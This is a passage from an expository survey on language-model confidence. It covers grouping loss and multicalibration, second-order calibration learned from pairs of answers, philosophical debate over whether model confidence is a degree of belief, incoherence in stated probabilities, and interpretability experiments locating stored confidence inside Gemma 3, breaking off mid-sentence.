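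ECE can't detect grouping loss, because it uses only confidence and accuracy. Finding it requires other information about the questions, such as their subject. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Over the whole set, confidence was close to the share of right answers. But when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The grouping loss they detected was under 2% of the total Brier score, but their method gives only a lower bound, and an average over all questions can stay small even when confidence is badly wrong for a few small groups.

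The relevant groups may not have obvious names like "Indian people". To find such groups, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, trained a network to place questions close together if a model's confidence was off in the same direction on them, then averaged the errors among neighbours. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, they often found overconfidence on some kinds of question and underconfidence on others. These errors can cancel out in the overall figures. But for some combinations of model and benchmark, the error was much the same across questions.

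Multicalibration is a partial remedy. It requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies this to groups of prompts and replies. If medicine is on the list, medical answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. But the guarantee covers only the listed groups, so the model could still be overconfident about children's doses and underconfident about the rest of medicine.

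One way to look for what a model's confidence misses is to train a second predictor to estimate the model's loss. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) tested this on classifiers simpler than language models. The second predictor improved most on a classifier's own estimate of its loss when the classifier was far from multicalibrated, and the gain was negligible when the classifier was well calibrated overall.

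### Two flips of one coin

Calibration can also hide what kind of uncertainty a probability expresses. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) compares a coin that a model recognises as fair with a coin whose bias it can't identify. In the extreme case, the second coin always lands the same way, but the model has no information about which way. If half of such coins always land heads and half always land tails, a calibrated model gives heads a 50% probability for both kinds of coin. The uncertainty is aleatoric for the fair coin but entirely epistemic for the one-sided coin.

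The difference appears when the model has to predict two flips of the same coin:

| Calibrated prediction | Fair coin | One-sided coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one flip | 50% | 50% |
| Heads on both flips | 25% | 50% |
| Heads on the second flip, given heads on the first | 50% | 100% |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.25 |

The covariance is the probability of two heads minus the square of the probability of one head. It is zero for the fair coin because the first flip carries no information about the second. It is positive for the one-sided coin because the first flip reveals the second. Johnson and colleagues compare this to an exam in which a student peeks at someone else's answer. Peeking helps only a student who doesn't already know the answer, so how much a model's prediction improves after it is shown one answer measures how much it doesn't know.

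### Learning from pairs of answers

The same calculation works for any question. Take all the questions that a model treats alike, and let $p$ be the real probability that someone answering one of them would give the answer $y$. This probability may vary from question to question. A model calibrated on single answers gives $y$ the average of $p$. Two people who answer the same question independently will both say $y$ with probability $p^2$, so a model calibrated on pairs gives "$y$ twice" the average of $p^2$. Therefore

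$$\hat p(y,y) - \hat p(y)^2 = \mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mathbb{E}[p]^2 = \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the questions that the model treats alike. The result is the grouping loss for that answer, and the model can compute it without access to any real probability.

A predictor is second-order calibrated if it correctly reports the average and variance of the real probabilities within such a group. With several possible answers, it also has to report how their probabilities vary together. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers. A developer can therefore train for it with the usual cross-entropy, using examples that each contain a question and two independent answers.

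The variance also limits how far the model's probabilities can be from the true ones. If a calibrated pair predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 with a variance of at most 0.0005, then for at least 95% of the coins that get this prediction, the true probability of heads is within $\sqrt{0.0005/0.05} = 0.1$ of 0.5, or between 0.4 and 0.6.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. Their best pair-trained network had an average estimated epistemic variance of 0.054, close to its actual squared error of 0.052. For an ensemble of eight ordinary networks, where disagreement between members is used to estimate ignorance, the estimate was 0.014 and the actual error was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling part of each picture,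 the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 although its error rose to 0.148. The pair-trained network's estimate was 0.153, and its error was 0.150.

For text, they trained a small language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training replies were randomly chosen true statements, for example that the digit is even or how to spell it. A low probability for a reply is hard to interpret here, because many other replies are equally true. They therefore divided the probability of a reply by its probability after the model had seen the same reply as another person's answer:

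$$C = \frac{\hat p(y)}{\hat p(y \mid y)}$$

$C$ for heads is 1 with the fair coin and 0.5 with the one-sided coin. If the model is calibrated on pairs, a reply has at most a $1 - C$ chance of being one the real source would never give.

The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. It gave one reply, which spelled the digit as "seven", a probability of about 0.2%. After it had seen the same reply, that probability rose to 2.4%, so $C$ was 0.094. For "That's an even number", $C$ was 0.53. These values are close to the one-in-ten chance that a random digit is seven and the one-in-two chance that it is even. Some estimates were less accurate, with replies that the digit was six scoring between 0.25 and 0.29. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below $1-C$. Filtering by $C$ left no more false statements than filtering by token probability or sampling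 agreement. A few malformed replies scored far above 1, which could not happen if the model were calibrated. The experiment is only a proof of principle, because the model had just 19 million parameters and was trained on this one task.

### Measuring second-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from pairs to any number of independent answers per question. With enough answers, a model can learn the distribution of the real probabilities within a group as well as their variance. This gives the usual division of entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts a meaning researchers can check. If the predicted distribution of probabilities is right, the aleatoric part equals the average real aleatoric uncertainty across all cases with the same prediction.

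Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, ask how many pairs it takes to measure the error of a model that reports a probability $m$ and an epistemic variance $\sigma^2$. For yes-or-no outcomes they define the error as

$$\text{CE}_2 = \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_1 - m| + \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\eta_2 - (m^2 + \sigma^2)\bigr|$$

Among cases with the same report, $\eta_1$ is how often one outcome is "yes", and $\eta_2$ is how often two independent outcomes for the same case are both "yes". If half the coins in a set always land "yes" and the other half always land "no", a model might report a mean of $m = 0.5$ and a variance of $\sigma^2 = 0$ for every coin. The first term of the error is then zero, because $\eta_1$ is also 0.5. But $\eta_2$ is 0.5, while the report implies $m^2 + \sigma^2 = 0.25$, so the error is 0.25.

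Ciosek and colleagues prove that, with a little random noise added to the reports, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The same calculation corrects the reports by replacing $m$ with $\eta_1$ and $\sigma^2$ with $\eta_2 - \eta_1^2$. In a simulation with 20 deliberately undertrained networks, 20,000 pairs reduced the second-order error from 0.37 to 0.04. These guarantees apply to the noisy reports. Without the noise or some other restriction, any estimation method stays wrong on some distributions, however many pairs it uses. The experiments used small classifiers and labels from crowd workers, so the method still needs to be tested on language models.

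Second-order calibration also has a grouping problem. If fair and one-sided coins are equally common and the model can't tell them apart, it should assign two heads a probability of 37.5%, which implies a variance of 0.125 in the chance of heads. That variance is correct on average but wrong for every coin, because it should be 0 for the fair coins and 0.25 for the one-sided ones.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a criterion that needs no pairs. It applies to models that output several candidate probabilities $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ for each case, as an ensemble does. Such a model is epistemically calibrated if, among all cases with the same candidates, the outcome occurs with a frequency $r$ equal to their mean. Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to the variance of the candidates matching their average squared distance from $r$, and derives an estimate of the error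 that converges to the true value as data accumulate. But the squared distance always contains the variance:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (r - \phi_i)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\phi) + (r - \bar\phi)^2$$

Subtracting the variance leaves only the error of the mean $\bar\phi$. A model that reports the candidates 0% and 100% for every fair coin would therefore pass, with a variance of 0.25, although nothing is left to learn about these coins. A model that reports 50% twice for every one-sided coin would also pass, with a variance of zero. Epistemic calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration because it checks the mean separately for each set of candidates, but it doesn't test whether the reported variance is correct.

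### Why single outcomes are not enough

If each coin is flipped only once, the record is half heads and half tails whether every coin is fair or half the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails. A method that uses only this record must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Flipping more coins once each doesn't help. Ahdritz and colleagues make the same point with X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly show the need for a cast, half clearly don't, and the model can't distinguish them. With one doctor's label per scan, the two cases look the same. With a second, independent label, the doctors would disagree on half the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

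The second answer has to be drawn independently of the first. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* that a model trained on pairs that repeat a single outcome recovers only the total uncertainty. If the second coin flip were copied from the first, even fair coins would show two heads half the time, and the covariance would be 0.25. Web text has a milder form of this problem because pages often copy one another.

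Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't supply the missing answer either, because the samples come from the model's distribution. A model that assigns heads a 50% probability will answer "heads" in about half of its samples for either kind of coin.

Single outcomes can be enough to show what a model does not know if one makes further assumptions. If all coins from the same mint behave alike, flipping two of them once each is as informative as flipping one twice. Ensembles and Bayesian methods rely on similar assumptions about which patterns are plausible. When Johnson and colleagues gave two such methods plenty of data from a curve that didn't fit their assumptions, both predicted the wrong shape with high confidence. Such assumptions are sometimes unavoidable. For example, Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome happens only once.

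People easily mistake an average guarantee for one about an individual case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this mistake for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers that should contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. That rate is an average over cases, and no method can guarantee it for each individual case without assumptions about the data. Yet some applied papers present these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

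### Questions with one right answer

It might seem that coins are a poor model for factual questions. Australia has one capital, and chance plays no part in which city it is. All uncertainty about the answer is therefore epistemic, and low confidence can only mean that the model doesn't know. (The same is true in mathematics, where further computation may remove the uncertainty.)

This is correct about the kind of uncertainty. Ciosek and colleagues show that if every case has a fixed outcome and a model reports all its variance, $m(1-m)$, as epistemic, its second-order error is exactly twice its ordinary calibration error, so a calibrated model is also second-order calibrated. Pairs of answers add no information, because two people who know the capital will give the same answer. But the assumption of a fixed outcome can fail for questions with several acceptable answers. In the photograph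 experiment, a network that treated every label as fixed reported a variance of 0.142, more than twice its actual error of 0.065.

The grouping problem remains even when every question has exactly one right answer, as the questions about birth dates did. If this is also true in the chemistry and law example, the 30% of answers that the model gets wrong are all due to ignorance. Its 70% confidence correctly implies that overall error rate, but doesn't show that the ignorance is confined to law.

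Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, give the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer but gets only 80% right. It gets the others wrong because it confuses minutes with hours. Its mean squared error is 0.17, and correcting the confidence to 0.8 lowers this to 0.16. Dey and colleagues divide the error into chance in the outcomes, information missing from the confidence score, and the part that recalibration can remove. Anyone who could see which questions involve the confusion could predict every wrong answer, so the remaining 0.16 comes entirely from missing information and not from chance.

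Dividing the questions into ever smaller groups eventually leaves one question in each. Each answer is then either right or wrong, so only a confidence of 1 or 0 would leave no grouping loss. Assigning those confidences correctly would require a way to tell which answers are right. A model that makes mistakes it can't detect therefore can't avoid some grouping, and a reasonable standard is whether its confidence reflects the differences between questions that it could have learned to recognise.

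### What this costs each interpretation

The distributional interpretation can explain why base models are calibrated, but the confidence it describes applies to a set of questions. The set depends on which questions the model fails to distinguish, and a user usually can't find out what those are. Someone with a question about Indian history might be relying on a track record that comes mostly from questions about American history. The distribution over single answers is also the wrong statistic for separating ignorance from ambiguity, since two models can match it equally well and differ completely on pairs of answers. A defender of the interpretation can reply that a distribution over pairs does contain this information, and that a model can learn it through ordinary next-token training.

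That reply is a problem for the reasoning interpretation. The model trained on digits of π produced a useful measure of its own ignorance without any training in self-assessment, so a model's ability to signal ignorance is weak evidence that it reasoned about its answer. Reasoning also doesn't remove the limits on learning from single outcomes. A model that reasons carefully about an X-ray may still be unable to learn, from one label per scan, whether its uncertainty comes from an ambiguous scan or from gaps in its own knowledge.

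If a model's confidence came from reasoning about its particular answer, that reasoning could reveal that the model had confused minutes with hours and lower its confidence in that answer alone. This would reduce the grouping loss, but a learned association between unit conversions and errors could also reduce it.

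## When confidence counts as a model's degree of belief

A model can give "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 without believing, to any degree, that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The probability is assigned to an answer, whereas a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence, is a mental state about a proposition and helps explain what its holder does. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe confidence to language models mean it literally. They also argue that models may well have degrees of belief, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, the usual measurements may not track them.

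### What researchers mean

A sentence like "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" looks like a description, and researchers back it with measurements, so the presumption is that they mean it literally. Keeling and Street then reject the two most obvious non-literal readings. Researchers ascribe confidence about who directed a film, not only about which token comes next, so such sentences aren't just shorthand for next-token probabilities. Researchers also say they aim to build honest models, which report the confidence they actually have, so they don't only want useful numbers, whatever produces them. Some researchers warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, a warning that makes sense only if a model's confidence can differ from the number it gives.

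The argument is convincing about what researchers mean, but it can't show that they are right, since chemists also meant literally what they wrote about phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Some decision theorists treat a credence as a formal construct that an observer derives from someone's consistent choices. Others treat it as a real state that causes behaviour. Keeling and Street think researchers have the real state in mind, because researchers want to learn how a model processes a question. A computer can have such a state only if beliefs are defined by the role they play and computations can fill that role.

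A model's own reports of confidence are weak evidence that it has degrees of belief, since training on human language would produce those reports whether or not it did. A better approach is to look for the best explanation of the model's abilities. For example, some models can move through a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. They may do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, or by using statistical patterns in language.

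Researchers have also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal states. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement the model is processing is true. So the network contains information about truth, but that information need not be a belief. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could detect those just as well. And even a state that did work like a belief might not come in degrees.

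### Temperature and the choice of tokens

Any single stated percentage depends partly on chance. Repeating the question averages this out, but the distribution of replies also depends on settings outside the network. Suppose a model has to name Australia's capital in one word. The same logits give these probabilities at three temperatures:

| Answer | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
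|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3.69 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Sydney | 2.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Melbourne | 0 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In 100 runs the model would answer "Canberra" about 95, 80 or 61 times, depending on the column. If the model has a degree of belief, that belief presumably lies in its parameters, which are the same in all three columns. It is hard to see how a number that the user changes with a slider could measure it.

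Keeling and Street reply that the training temperature is not arbitrary, because training fitted the model's parameters to text at that temperature, and any other temperature distorts the result. The same reasoning applies to top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. A threshold of 1 removes no tokens, but with a threshold of 0.75, only "Canberra" would remain and agreement would be 100%.

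This is a good reason to prefer 0.80 to the other two figures, but it doesn't show that 0.80 expresses a belief. Keeling and Street acknowledge that they know of no mechanism that would make a model's degrees of belief show up in its spread of answers. Their reply also distinguishes measuring a belief from improving calibration. If the training temperature is the right one for measuring belief, then when Kadavath and colleagues raised the temperature to fix calibration, they corrected the model's overconfidence rather than revealing that it had been less confident all along.

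Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they apply to tokens and beliefs apply to propositions. Say someone asks whether Canberra is the capital, and the model gives 0.60 to "Yes", 0.15 to other affirmations, 0.10 to denials, 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.03 to irrelevant words. There are at least three candidates for its degree of belief:

- The probability of "Yes" is 0.60, but this ignores "Correct" and "Sure".
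- All affirmations together have 0.75, but this lets irrelevant words lower the figure.
- Affirmations as a share of affirmations and denials come to 0.75/0.85, or 0.88, but this discards "Probably", which does express an attitude to the proposition.

Keeling and Street reject all three and see no obvious way to combine the probability of "Yes" with the probability of "Probably". They add that rewording the question can change these probabilities, and that nothing makes one wording the correct one.

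### Belief as readiness to say yes

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the third candidate. They define a model's credence in a proposition $p$ as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of all replies that assent to the question "Is it the case that $p$?", and $ds(p)$ is the total for replies that dissent. They leave out hedged replies on purpose. "I am quite sure that $p$" contains an assent and a comment on the speaker's own state. Whether the comment fits the model's degree of belief is a separate question, and nobody could investigate it if the comment had already gone into the measurement.

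That is a fair reason, but the definition gives strange results for a model that hedges a lot. If "Probably" has a probability of 0.89, "Yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.01, the credence is 0.10/0.11, or 0.91, and it is based on only about a ninth of the model's replies. The definition also fixes one form of question, so it doesn't solve the problem of wording. And it covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it would fail for a model that lies.

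The formula yields a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues argue that the number is a degree of belief only if truth is the standard for whether the underlying state is correct. If someone who isn't a head chef believes she is one, she has made a mistake, but she makes none by imagining it. A base model's internal states are judged only by how well they help predict text, so a false picture of the world that predicted text more efficiently would not be a defect. Base models therefore have no beliefs on this account, even if they represent the world. Training that rewards truthful answers can change the standard, so tuned models may have beliefs, although Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward answers they think are true, which may be false.

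If base models have no beliefs and tuned models may have them, then good calibration is not a sign of belief. Measurements show that base models' confidence is better calibrated than that of tuned models, which are often badly overconfident.

### Standards for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, put less weight on what a system was trained for. Evolution selected humans for reproduction and not for true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in some matters because it helps. A network might likewise track truth because doing so helps it to predict text. They propose to look for beliefs inside the network, since a model has no money to bet and its behaviour offers limited evidence, while researchers can inspect and alter every internal state. A state is more belief-like the better it meets four standards:

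- Accuracy: where the model should know the answer, the state mostly matches the truth.
- Coherence: the states for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are opposed, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- Uniformity: one method of reading the state works for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it writes. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should get worse at advising someone who is about to walk out into the rain.

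An earlier experiment by the same two philosophers shows that accuracy alone is not enough to establish that a probe measures a model's beliefs. Probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences, even after some training on other negations. The probes had probably found something that only coincided with truth. Such coincidences are hard to avoid because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are also easy to verify online. The pattern that marks truth can also differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. These results come from simple probes on older models, and other experiments have since looked for internal signals of confidence itself.

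### Incoherent probabilities

Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, and a model's stated probabilities often don't. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models on 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics. They asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. Then they combined the replies into sums that must equal zero, such as

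$$P(\text{rainy}) + P(\text{cold and not rainy}) - P(\text{rainy or cold}) = 0$$

The models ran at temperatures of 0 and 1, answering every question five times at 1. Their deviations followed a pattern also found in human subjects. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs were near zero, sums with one extra plus sign were too high, and sums with two extra were too high by roughly twice as much. Larger models deviated less, but none was coherent.

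One explanation is that the beliefs are coherent and the reports are not. In the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment, a person draws $N$ mental samples from an underlying probability $\theta$ and combines them with a prior centred on one half, whose strength is $\beta$. The average report is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, every report is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$. If the model's coherent probabilities are 0.4 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain and 0.6 for either rain or cold, the reports are 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58. The first two should add up to the third, but $0.42 + 0.26 - 0.58 = 0.10$. Every report includes the same added 0.1, so the excess depends on how many more reports are added than subtracted.

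Zhu and Griffiths favour this account but call its application to language models a conjecture. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits their data equally well. A system that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce the same kind of pattern, with an excess of 0.5 in the sum above, yet it would have no beliefs about the weather. The pattern therefore shows that incoherent reports don't rule out coherent beliefs, but it can't show that such beliefs lie behind the reports.

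Incoherent beliefs still count as beliefs under the distinction Hofweber and colleagues draw between irrational and arational systems. An irrational system breaks norms that apply to it, while an arational one, such as a toaster, is not subject to such norms. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, and someone without beliefs could not be irrational in this way. Hofweber and colleagues therefore treat $cr(p) + cr(\text{not } p) = 1$ as a norm for believers and leave it out of their definition of credence.

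The norm of coherence follows from aiming at truth. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in a statement and 0.4 in its negation. Its squared errors add up to 0.20 if the statement is true and 1.00 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would give 0.18 and 0.98, so they are more accurate either way. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts. The norm doesn't apply to a base model, because the text it has to predict is full of contradictions. A tuned model has to both aim at truth and predict text, and its incoherence may show that it learned its training text well.

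Incoherence counts directly against a model's rationality, but only indirectly against its having beliefs. People who commit the conjunction fallacy rate "A and B" as more probable than "A", yet psychologists don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein still require some coherence, because without it the question of what the model believes has no answer.

Newer models are more coherent in some respects. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports conjunction errors on 0 to 10% of English items across five models, and none for Claude Opus 4.6. The same models still moved their probabilities the wrong way in 28 to 33% of items that varied the dose of some cause. Measured coherence also depends on how the probability is obtained. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation, which should sum to 1, missed that total by 0.293 when the researchers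 used the first token and by 0.122 when they used stated probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability. This law requires, for example, that the chance of a delay equal the average of its chances in rain and in dry weather, weighted by how likely each is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. The persistent violations were specific to particular questions and were a sign of error on them, so they are not just random noise in the models' reports.

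Even perfect coherence would not favour the reasoning interpretation, because frequencies counted from a single set of cases obey the rules of probability without any reasoning. Incoherence doesn't refute the distributional interpretation either. "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" are different contexts, and a distribution over text need not give them probabilities of "yes" that add up to one.

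### One number behind many decisions

Another test is whether ascribing a belief to a model helps to predict what it does. According to interpretationism, this is all that having a belief amounts to. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social science experiments with unknown results. They requested 16 outputs per case, including a probability, a verbal rating, a practical decision and a series of bets. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, the supposed degree of belief, had to account for all 16 outputs.

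The bets and decisions came in matched versions. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability exceeds one third. An instruction to act above a probability of 33.3% should lead to the same choice, and so should an instruction to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

In the most capable models, the hidden number inferred from some outputs predicted the others well, ranking 80 to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. The predictions also held for kinds of instruction and subject areas not used in the fitting. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief,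 but don't consistently convert them into numbers.

This is the best evidence so far that "degree of belief" usefully describes how capable models behave, at least in one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. It is not evidence of reasoning, because a simple formula could pass the test perfectly by computing a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, printing the result and accepting every bet above the right threshold. Nobody would say that the formula reasons, though an interpretationist might accept that it has a very minimal sort of belief.

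Smolin and Wilder also had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about one case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the probabilities came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. To that extent, the belief belongs to the model in one particular conversation rather than to the trained network.

### The argument from the training objective

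Many sceptics think these tests are unnecessary. They argue that a model's confidence is only statistics because developers trained the model to predict text. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments of this form. If the argument is that beliefs are unnecessary as an explanation, two conditions have to hold.

Explaining a model's confidence by its training usually doesn't rule out explaining it by belief. Neurons explain why a woman reaches for her umbrella, and so does her belief that it is raining. A sceptic has to reject human beliefs on the same grounds or say why the two levels of explanation conflict only in machines. "Predicting the next token" also covers many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and a network trained on this objective might memorise the answer or learn to add. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière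 and Buckner (2026) call the inference from the objective to everything a model does the "redescription fallacy", and add that this inference ignores post-training.

To count against attributing beliefs to a model, the explanation from training must also be better than the explanation from beliefs. It is simpler, since it assumes no mental states, but that is a reason to prefer it only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues object that "it was trained to predict text" fits any output. Likewise, one could explain all human behaviour as matter in motion, but that explanation wouldn't let anyone predict what a person will do.

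This reply rebuts the slogan but not the more careful argument from cross-entropy, which correctly predicted where calibration would appear. But that argument doesn't explain how a model arrives at its confidence in a single answer, so the two explanations are compatible here.

Other sceptics argue that a model can't have mental states because of its history, for instance because it never shared thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it is hard to show that a network trained on text and human ratings has learned nothing about readers' minds, and that philosophers disagree about what history a mental state requires. Hofweber and colleagues also rely on history when they argue that base models lack beliefs, so the second reply can also be made against their argument.

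Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training can sometimes explain a behaviour away. Training text contains many reports of conscious experience, so a model's own reports of it are no reason to think the model conscious. The same worry applies to stated confidence, since a model could learn when people write "95%" without assessing anything. The argument from training is therefore stronger against a stated percentage than against the idea that the network has degrees of belief. Machine-checked proofs that AI found in 2026 show that models can complete long derivations, but they don't settle what a model's stated confidence reflects.

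### What would count as evidence

A model could have degrees of belief whether its confidence reflects reasoning or its learned distribution, since a person can also hold a belief out of habit. Telling the two apart requires evidence about what produces the model's confidence in a particular answer.

These findings would support the reasoning interpretation:

- A relevant fact against the answer lowers confidence and an irrelevant one of the same length doesn't, even in questions about invented countries that appear in no training text.
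- When researchers alter the internal state that carries one such fact, confidence changes in the direction that the fact would justify.
- Confidence is lower for the particular answers that contain a mistake, after allowing for the topic, the difficulty of the question and how common the answer is in text.
- The same internal procedure adjusts confidence in different subjects, as a general rule of inference would.

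These would support the distributional interpretation:

- Confidence rises with the number of times an answer appears in the training text, although the evidence for it stays the same.
- Rewording a question without changing its logic shifts confidence substantially.
- A simple predictor that has only the wording, the topic and the frequency of the answer reproduces the model's confidence, even on questions where researchers have changed the relevant facts.

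## What stated confidence measures inside the model

In 2026 several groups looked inside language models to trace how they arrive at the confidence they state. Their experiments show that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right.

### First-order and second-order accounts

The distinction between first-order and second-order accounts comes from a long dispute about how people and animals form confidence in a decision. Someone watching a cloud of moving dots uses a first-order readout when they pick the direction the evidence favours and are more confident the more strongly the evidence favours it. A pianist who winces after hitting a wrong key is making a second-order evaluation, because they are reacting to the sound of the note, which they did not use to choose the key.

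On a first-order account, confidence in a choice between two options can't fall below 50%, because evidence against the chosen option would have led to the other choice. It can on a second-order account, where confidence below 50% amounts to noticing one's own mistake.

In a language model, the signal behind the answer is its token probabilities, so a first-order readout would suit the distributional interpretation. The reasoning interpretation needs a second-order process, but finding one would not be enough to establish it. (Second-order accounts have nothing to do with second-order calibration, which concerns pairs of answers.)

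### Where the network stores its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran most of their experiments on the company's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 77% of the trivia questions correctly. The researchers then showed it each question again with its own answer, and it chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing any reasoning. These ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

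The network's internal state at each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In this prompt, the answer ends with a line break, and the request to rate the answer comes afterwards. If the state at the line break already contains the confidence, the network must have computed it before reading the request.

The researchers altered the model's internal state in several ways. One of them, steering, adds a fixed pattern to that state. To get the pattern, they took the average state at the line break for 25 answers with the highest confidence and subtracted the average for 25 with the lowest. They used only correct answers so that the difference would not reflect correctness. Adding the pattern at the line break raised the confidence the model then stated, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The same procedure one token later had no effect.

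Patching restores one part of a damaged computation. The researchers replaced the tokens of 200 high-confidence answers with uninformative averages, and stated confidence dropped to the lowest level. They then restored the original state at one position in one layer. Restoring it at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it one token later recovered none. Because the recovery was partial, the line break is probably not the only route to the stated confidence.

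These results could still mean that the line break holds a copy of the answer, which later layers use to compute confidence. Kumaran and colleagues therefore swapped line-break states between questions. When they replaced the state for a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the confidence rating fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers of similar confidence disrupted the output somewhat but did not consistently raise or lower the rating.

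Attention lets a model draw on the states at earlier tokens when it computes the state at a later one, and researchers can block it between any two positions. With a short prompt for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the final position to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking it to an irrelevant token. Blocking attention from the final position to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer in earlier layers had a similar effect. So the network seems to gather information from the answer, store a confidence at the line break, and retrieve it when producing the rating. In the longer prompt with ten levels, blocking attention from the final position to the line break had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred tokens in between could pass the information on.

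A smaller Qwen model showed a similar pattern, as did Gemma on mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams. This is evidence against the idea that models produce a confidence only when asked, but a stored confidence could still be first-order.

The first evidence for a second-order account comes from interventions on the model's state at the token just before the answer. That state directly produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, so if stated confidence were read from those probabilities, changing the state should change the stated confidence. Steering the state, patching it and replacing it with an average all left stated confidence unchanged. A probe could still read some information about stated confidence at that position, about a quarter as much as at the line break, but the model did not appear to use it.

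In the reasoning model Magistral Small, however, replacing the line-break state with an average also had no effect, although patching and swapping that state did. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since information about confidence was spread over the reasoning trace and the model could retrieve it from there. Redundant copies might also mask a role for the answer-producing position in Gemma, so the null result there is only suggestive evidence that the position plays no role.

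### What token probabilities leave out

Kumaran and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in stated confidence token probabilities could explain. From the logarithms of each answer's token probabilities they computed six summaries: the mean, the minimum, the maximum, the variance, and the values for the first and last token. They then added the activations at the line break, which are the numbers that make up the internal state there, and calculated the gain:

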